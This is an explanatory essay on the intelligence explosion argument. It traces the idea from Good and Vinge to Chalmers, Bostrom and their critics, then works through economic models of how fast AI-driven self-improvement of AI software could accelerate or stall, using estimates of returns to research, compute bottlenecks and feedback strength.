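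METR's long-run figures show the 50% time horizon doubling about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models. These doublings were probably not equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have come from gains in that easier range.

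Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both can be true because task length has so little effect on success in their data. At that doubling rate, the tasks a model can do become about 22 times longer in a year. If a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, a 22-fold increase lowers it by about 9, which is roughly how much success rates rise each year.

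The failure rate is the more useful of the two for someone who wants to rely on AI. If failures on 1.5-hour tasks kept halving at that pace from 30% in 2025, they would fall to about 7% in 2030 but wouldn't reach 1% until the second half of the 2030s. Mertens and colleagues consider their projections a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But a new training method could speed up progress, as reinforcement learning did for mathematics.

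Progress on real work at AI companies is substantial but slower than benchmarks suggest. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam finds a growing gap between such results and forecasts based on METR's chart.

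Nobody can yet say how fast AI is improving at skills that depend on judgement. METR has only a few tasks that test them, and human reviewers grade the results with labels such as "borderline above the bar", which can't be doubled or halved. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

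## Why might AI that improves AI become superintelligent quickly?

AI systems improve today mainly because people improve them. The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the possibility that AI could do that work itself. It comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose early dates for such an explosion have passed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop that condition, which appears in the full passage reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's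 *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

### From Good to Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the word *singularity* for this idea in 1983 and popularized it in a 1993 essay. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), he meant the point at which machine intelligence exceeds ours and begins improving itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. People now use the word more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we were already in the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* pointed out, however, that people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

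In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simple numerical argument for why the process would be fast. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). But nothing physical can double forever, and chip factories wouldn't work faster just because the designers did. Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate.

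In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked a more general question, which was how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve those abilities, and looked for an answer in human evolution. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours one only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy use. As MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) explains, Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of our ancestors' brains that the returns to brain size had been rising. This evidence is about human evolution and may not apply to AI research.

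Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises. The most important is the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled how fast AI could improve. In his model, the rate of progress equals the design effort put into AI divided by how hard AI is to improve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in Bostrom's example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

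### The premises

With the assumptions about speed and about other skills written out, the argument is:

1. AI will reach human level at designing AI.
2. It can then produce a better designer than itself.
3. Each gain in design ability allows a further gain of at least similar size.
4. Each cycle of improvement is short.
5. Skill at designing AI carries over to other skills.
6. Nothing stops the process early.
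7. So AI will soon be far more able than people in practically every field.

If the gains shrink with each cycle of self-improvement, progress levels off. If the cycles are long, superintelligence may still arrive, but slowly. If skill at designing AI doesn't carry over to other skills, the result could be an AI that is brilliant at AI research but worse than people at other things. Good didn't have to argue that this skill carries over, because he started from a machine that was already better than people at everything. Today's version of the argument starts earlier, with AI that is good at AI research, so it needs a reason to expect the other skills to follow.

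Even reaching human level at AI design takes more than programming. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out. They often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. An AI could therefore write all of a laboratory's code and still be poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

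Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to something better because programs and learning methods can nearly always be improved. It would also be surprising if evolution had happened to stop at the highest intelligence possible. But matching one human researcher wouldn't be enough, because building a leading AI system takes thousands of people, working with tools and knowledge that others left them.

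### What rewriting its own code would add

AI that improves AI might become superintelligent quickly partly because it can be copied. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and nobody can transfer what she knows to a colleague overnight. A company can copy a trained model as easily as any other large file, so one good AI researcher could become ten thousand if there were enough chips to run them.

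Ten thousand copies of an AI wouldn't necessarily do ten thousand times the work, since they would tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Yudkowsky himself mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, and AI systems could exchange information faster. But the players also got in each other's way by disagreeing about the best move, which faster communication wouldn't always fix.

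AIs that do AI research could also think faster than people. Yudkowsky guesses that if human researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI might progress only about fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to run. Even a much smaller speedup in progress would be dramatic.

The third advantage is that an AI can have direct access to its own design. It can read the code of its scaffold or its training program, change a copy, test it and discard it if it fails. People can't do that with their brains. However, most of a model's ability is in its weights, and improving those takes another training run. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney say such a run requires tens of thousands of specialist chips.

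"Self-improvement" would therefore mostly mean that an AI trains a successor. Good's argument still works in that case, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement to include both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds a new system. But each new generation would require its own training run, which makes it harder to keep the cycles short.

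### Does each gain lead to another as large?

If each generation of AI is 10% better at design than the one before, design ability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, design ability levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still finds it plausible that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, because small differences in ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person of his time would have designed nothing important.

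David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes two good objections to this example. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, the example shows skill at design, which is different from intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

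Thorstad's main point is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Thorstad says an AI doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

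In the chip example, transistor counts still kept doubling for four decades because companies increased their research effort enough to make up for the harder problems. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra effort, and each improvement would let it supply more. The outcome then depends on whether the effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But these ratings are a misleading measure, because a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A chess player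 rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence that fast growth would last. A model from 1960 fitted the past growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected instead that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Extending a rapid trend in AI by many orders of magnitude could be the same mistake. Thorstad accepts, though, that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond what we know. He therefore has a strong case against self-improvement producing AI as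 far above us as we are above mice, but a much weaker one against it producing AI that is clearly better than the best human researchers.

### Brains, tools and bottlenecks

François Chollet, the software engineer who later devised the ARC puzzles, objected to the idea of improving a mind in isolation. In a 2017 essay he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, who never learned to read, would have solved none of the problems that scientists solve today. He also saw no reason to think that a cleverer machine would take over the world, since very intelligent people don't.

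*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with things like tools. Our brains are much like those of our ancestors, so the difference between a stone axe and a space station must come mostly from techne.

Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's reasoning would also show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies and environments too, and people built rockets even though the cleverest chimpanzees never have. He compares people to cars of the same make and model with the same engine, so we can't judge how large the gap between minds could be from the gap between an average person and a genius. This is a convincing answer to the claim that an explosion is impossible. Chollet's prehistoric child is also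 a poor comparison for a language model, which starts with much of what our culture has written down.

Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. If AI did nine tenths of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster. Chollet thinks bottlenecks are why physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years, although far more people worked on it.

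Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames the way people organise research. He points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around shortages. But exponential growth can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with doubling every two years. An explosion within months would need the growth rate itself to rise.

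The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that machines could one day make the world economy double within weeks or months, but he doubts that one system would get far ahead of the rest. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes from many small innovations. Companies copy these, buy them from each other and build on them, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow everybody else combined.

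So far the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have models of similar strength, and the best at mathematics isn't the best at software engineering. But this evidence comes from a period when people still direct the research. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interviews expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, which would slow the copying that Hanson's argument relies on.

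Competition also makes it harder to stop the process. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose not to continue. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such AI, they agreed that it wouldn't, because another country might then build it first.

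### From AI research to every other skill

An AI that becomes far better than people at designing AI might not also become better at law, nursing or stand-up comedy. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, but Chalmers warns that this may not be true of machines. Riemer and Peter go further and deny that human and machine intelligence belong on a single scale.

Some methods of solving problems are more general than others in our world, even if none is best everywhere. Chollet thought mathematics ruled this out because, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems have no pattern to find, and our world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates how methods differ in generality with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of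 heads on the next toss at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row the chance is 5/6. A forecaster who always says 73% does well only with a coin that lands heads about that often, whereas this rule adapts to any biased coin. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated.

Chalmers also states the argument without assuming that general intelligence exists. He uses G for an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and H for another ability that people care about, such as legal reasoning. The argument requires only that a large enough increase in G will produce any given increase in H, so H can improve more slowly than G. If AI had to become a thousand times better at programming to become a hundred times better at legal reasoning, legal reasoning would still explode, but later.

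An AI that does AI research doesn't need a skill itself to build a system that has it. AlphaGo's builders weren't Go champions, and an AI that knew nothing about comforting a patient might likewise design a system that learned to do it well. This makes it much more plausible that ability in AI research would carry over to other skills, because that depends mainly on whether the research produces methods that work for many skills.

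There is good evidence that advances in AI methods carry over from one skill to others. Developers use similar kinds of neural network for text, pictures and the control of robots, and a better way of training them often helps with all three. For example, Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, succeeded at controlling simulated robots. One researcher who was interviewed said that recursive self-improvement seemed to improve "all capabilities across the board". Children learn from far fewer examples than AI models do, so such learning is possible. Finding a way for AI to do the same would be the most valuable discovery, because it would help most with skills for which data are scarce.

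Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, which is why a single index can summarise them reasonably well. This is weaker evidence than it seems that progress in one skill carries over to others. Developers usually train each new model with more computing power and better data than the last, and on mathematics, programming, writing and much else, so the scores could rise together even if progress in one skill did nothing for the others. A better test of carry-over would be to train a model further on AI research alone and then see whether it improved at drafting contracts or diagnosing illnesses.

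The main argument against carry-over from AI research to other skills is that many skills depend on information that can't be worked out by thinking alone. AI research suits AI unusually well because the experiments run on computers and produce scores. Go suits it even better. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, surpassed everything people knew about the game in three days by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with human reasoning. But AlphaGo Zero could play any number of realistic games because it knew the rules perfectly, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for a skill like calming a frightened child. Five of the researchers in the interviews thought that a shortage of data could hold back AI that does AI research, and one said that data limits how far self-improvement can go.

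Physical trials would slow AI more if they have to be long than if they only have to be numerous, because many trials can run at once. If a robot needs 100,000 hours of practice at lifting patients, a thousand robots can do it in 100 hours and share what they learn. But finding out whether a new hip implant lasts ten years takes ten years, however many patients receive one. A laboratory test or simulation might give the answer sooner, but somebody would first have to show that its results match what happens in patients.

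It may also be hard to collect training data for skills that involve human contact. A trainee therapist learns from real clients, who have to agree to take part and may not want a company to record what they say. Some clients will also prefer a human therapist however good the AI is, which would limit how many people use it but wouldn't show that it was worse at therapy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop several of these points in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and other inventions that took decades to change the economy. They argue that AI often has to learn from use in the real world, and that safety limits how fast this can happen. In their example, self-driving car companies had to start with few cars under easy conditions, and the data from each stage made the next one safe enough to try. A brilliant AI researcher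 could improve the software between stages but couldn't skip all of the stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, better AI research would bring machines level with people at these tasks but not far beyond. AI has since been more persuasive than human experts in one large study. This suggests that persuasion had more room for improvement than many people thought, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because changing someone's mind is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

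This argument is most convincing for driving, medicine and care work, where mistakes hurt people and practice takes time. It is less convincing for law, accounting or programming, where AI can learn a lot from documents and mistakes made while practicing do no harm. So if AI research suddenly sped up, AI's other skills would probably improve at very different speeds. Machines might far surpass the best mathematicians within a year, while surgeons were still waiting to find out whether the first AI-designed implants would last.

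## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out?

Self-improvement speeds up only if AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. An economic model that long predates language models reduces the question largely to one number, r.

### The basic model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model assumes that

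S = E^r

so r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. At r = 2, doubling E makes S four times as high. At r = 0.5, E has to quadruple before S doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Monthly research effort is then proportional to S, and the length of each doubling follows:

1. To double S, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
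2. The next doubling needs the same factor from a larger starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort.
3. There are now twice as many AI researchers, who supply effort twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
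|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At r = 0.7 progress continues, but a thousandfold gain takes decades instead of months. A human team of constant size would slow down even at r = 2, with successive doublings taking 6, 8.5 and 12 months, because its effort wouldn't grow as the software improved.

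At r = 2 each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. No real process can do that, because the 49th doubling would take less than a second, which is too short to train or test anything. A task must also need some minimum amount of computation, however good the software is. The model can describe how an acceleration starts, but a limit outside the model has to end it.

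### Estimating r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for several kinds of software and for the American economy. They used a slightly more general model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, I is current research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much having more researchers work on the problem at once helps, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. In this model r = λ/β, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic model above.

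| Technology | Best estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of practice needed | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Productivity of the American economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming that more research helps |

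The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Even these ranges are reliable only if the model is right and the researchers chose a good measure of effort. For the first four technologies, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each one. They had only one overall rate of improvement for each technology, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision, so they combined it with a deliberately vague starting guess about β and λ.

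Stockfish has much better data, because its developers test new versions constantly. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, which would imply an explosion. But this method works only if both have grown steadily for a long time. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole history, including a sudden jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got an r of 0.83, which would imply a slowdown.

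The Stockfish estimate also measures effort in tests, which need computing power as well as ideas. A million AI researchers with a fixed set of chips could propose more changes to Stockfish, but they couldn't run a million times as many test games.

The data for the American economy barely show that research raises productivity. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain about as much information on β and λ as three independent observations would. The low value of r therefore depends on assuming that research caused the growth, which is plausible but doesn't come from these data.

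### How large the jump could be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined an estimate of r with two other numbers. Their study, published by the research group Forethought, builds on earlier work there by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued that AI doing all AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. Davidson and Houlden started from an AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assumed that chips stay fixed and that no one pauses the work to check that it is safe.

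- *The initial speed-up.* When the AI takes over, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- *Returns to research.* r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This already allows for the need for computing power and for AI researchers getting cleverer as well as more numerous.
- *Room for improvement.* Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

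The limit is the least certain of the three. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They base the rest of their estimate on possible gains beyond human learning, such as better data, and say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

In thousands of simulated runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year in about 60% of them, and more than ten years of progress in about 20%. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, from both better chips and better software. Three such years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

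The 60% figure depends less on acceleration than it seems to. The estimate assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. A steady pace six times as fast as before would fit that into one year, even with r equal to 1. The probability distribution used for the initial speed-up puts about 60% of the probability above six. A large jump could therefore come mostly from the initial speed-up due to automation, with little further acceleration.

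Their probability that progress accelerates at all, also about 60%, follows from the range they chose for r. They spread r's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and about 58% of that scale lies above 1. The simulation adds no evidence on this point, and a range of 0.3 to 2 would lower the chance to about 37%.

In the simulation, r also falls by a fixed amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the software can improve ten-billion-fold, values near the middle of both ranges. That is about 33 doublings, so r falls by 0.036 each time and drops below 1 after the sixth. Progress would accelerate until the software was about 64 times as efficient, and each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

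Duplicated work makes the acceleration more gradual. Davidson and Houlden account for it by multiplying the exponent in the basic model by a number p, so each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. A lower p means that extra researchers add less. With r = 2 and p = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, and all the doublings together would take 38 months rather than 20. A lower p can't turn an acceleration into a slowdown, but it can give people more time to react.

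### The work that AI can't do

Until AI can do all the research, the remaining human work is a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI makes 90% of research work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. Automating 99% would raise the limit to a hundred times, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the work suggests. People could partly get around this limit by moving to the tasks that AI can't do.

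Better AI can also take over some of those tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of a 1% improvement in AI technology. The improvement raises the amount of research each unit of compute can do by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ were zero, AI would get ever faster at the same tasks, but research would still be limited by how fast people did the rest.

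A simple case shows how much μ matters. Suppose AI's own tasks are already instant, people still do 10% of the work, and μ = 0.5. One doubling of the software cuts the human share to about 7%, which raises the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 14 times. Each doubling therefore increases research effort by 41%, compared with 100% in the basic model. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r − μ) times as long, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for r, progress would slow down until AI could do the whole job.

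### When chips are scarce

Even AI that could do every research task would need computing power for experiments. How much that matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. If thinking and compute are equally important at the start, research output is

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute for experiments and L is the labour of human and AI researchers, both starting at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one can stand in for the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and when ρ is below zero, research needs some of each.

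Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −1 this limit is 2, so even unlimited AI labour can only double the pace of research. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 2⁵, or 32.

| AI labour multiplied by | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = −0.2 | Output as ρ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
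| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | No limit |

At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times the labour makes research ten times as fast, but another thousandfold increase less than triples that speed. Scarce compute could therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow a year of extraordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that ρ is zero, so in their model compute slows AI researchers but never caps the speed of research.

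Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company will use about σ% more compute per researcher. A σ above 1 means that compute and labour can largely replace each other, while a σ below 1 means that a shortage of either holds research back.

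Their two estimates of σ were 2.58 and −0.10. If the first is right, thinking can easily replace compute. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. The first counts raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if they were replacing labour with something cheaper. The second counts experiments close to the size of the leading models, which became more expensive relative to wages. If chips become ten times cheaper but the leading model needs a hundred times as much computation, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which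 suggests they couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. This is a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, though hardly proof, since the analysis has only 27 observations.

The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using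 the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as AI advances. In that case, even a human team of constant size would have made faster and faster progress, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the basic model.

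AI researchers could stretch a fixed supply of chips by designing experiments more carefully or by testing ideas on small models. If results from models a thousandth of the usual size carried over reliably to full-size ones, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already use these methods, so they would add to the acceleration only if AI kept getting better at them. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company test more directly whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute, by giving some teams more researchers, others more compute and others both. They suggest a survey of research managers as a cheaper substitute.

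### Training runs and easy targets

In the basic model, software improves continuously, but in practice many improvements take effect only when someone trains a new AI model. If each doubling needs a three-month training run, then at r = 2 the doublings would take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and after that they couldn't get any shorter. Progress would continue at four doublings a year, which is very fast but no longer accelerating.

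Better software can shorten the training run too. If it halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can train that model in half the time, train a better one in the same time, or do something in between. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which the company uses part of each gain to speed up training, and their main conclusion held.

New algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be worth much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If new algorithms generally help larger models more, software progress will fade once companies stop adding chips. But the difference may instead have arisen because researchers expected ever larger models and had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed amount of compute.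 AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for such methods.

Growing difficulty is already part of r, so treating it as a separate brake would count it twice. But r may differ between kinds of problem. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Observers have noticed that agents now contribute to AI research on their own, but only by solving the easiest problems. An early burst of discoveries could therefore be a poor guide to how fast agents will solve the rest.

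Suppose that training an AI involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the processes AI hasn't learned to improve.

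### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and Whitfill write in a note for METR (2026) that they studied the economics of self-improvement to help forecast whether AI's capabilities will grow faster than they have so far. In their paper, they examine whether progress could keep speeding up with no additional people, chips or other outside help, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Having AI do all the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

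The model follows an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

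The return to research is r. In the basic model, research effort doubles whenever the software does, so the other two quantities together equal 1 and the condition for self-improvement to speed up becomes r > 1. Today people still do much of the work, so those two quantities have to be estimated from data.

Cunningham and colleagues used these figures:

- *Return to research: 1.* Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year.
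- *Effect of algorithms on capability: 6.5.* This comes from the relationship between training compute and Epoch AI's capability index, on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute.

The product passes 1 if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

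The gain so far seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, and total research output should rise by less than staff productivity because research also needs compute. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

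At 9% a point, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half. If the number of people and chips stayed constant, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. In this calculation, AI is already adding to its own progress, but recent growth still depends on companies hiring more people and buying more chips.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first figure. In a newer estimate that the paper also lists, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% a point to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be more than enough. But if AI had made the staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. The return to research also comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that overstated r threefold for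 Stockfish. If the original estimate of 1 is overstated by as much, the threshold would be about 46%.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

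The calculation can't show whether an acceleration would carry over to skills outside AI research, because it uses a single index for all of AI's capabilities.

It also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. In the full model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, so together they could pass 1 even if neither does alone. The economic loops are slower because data centres take time to build, and local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

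AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. One of the most useful would be the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems that do research, for which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. But it didn't say what the share was, so it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

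## What have systems that rewrite their own code achieved?

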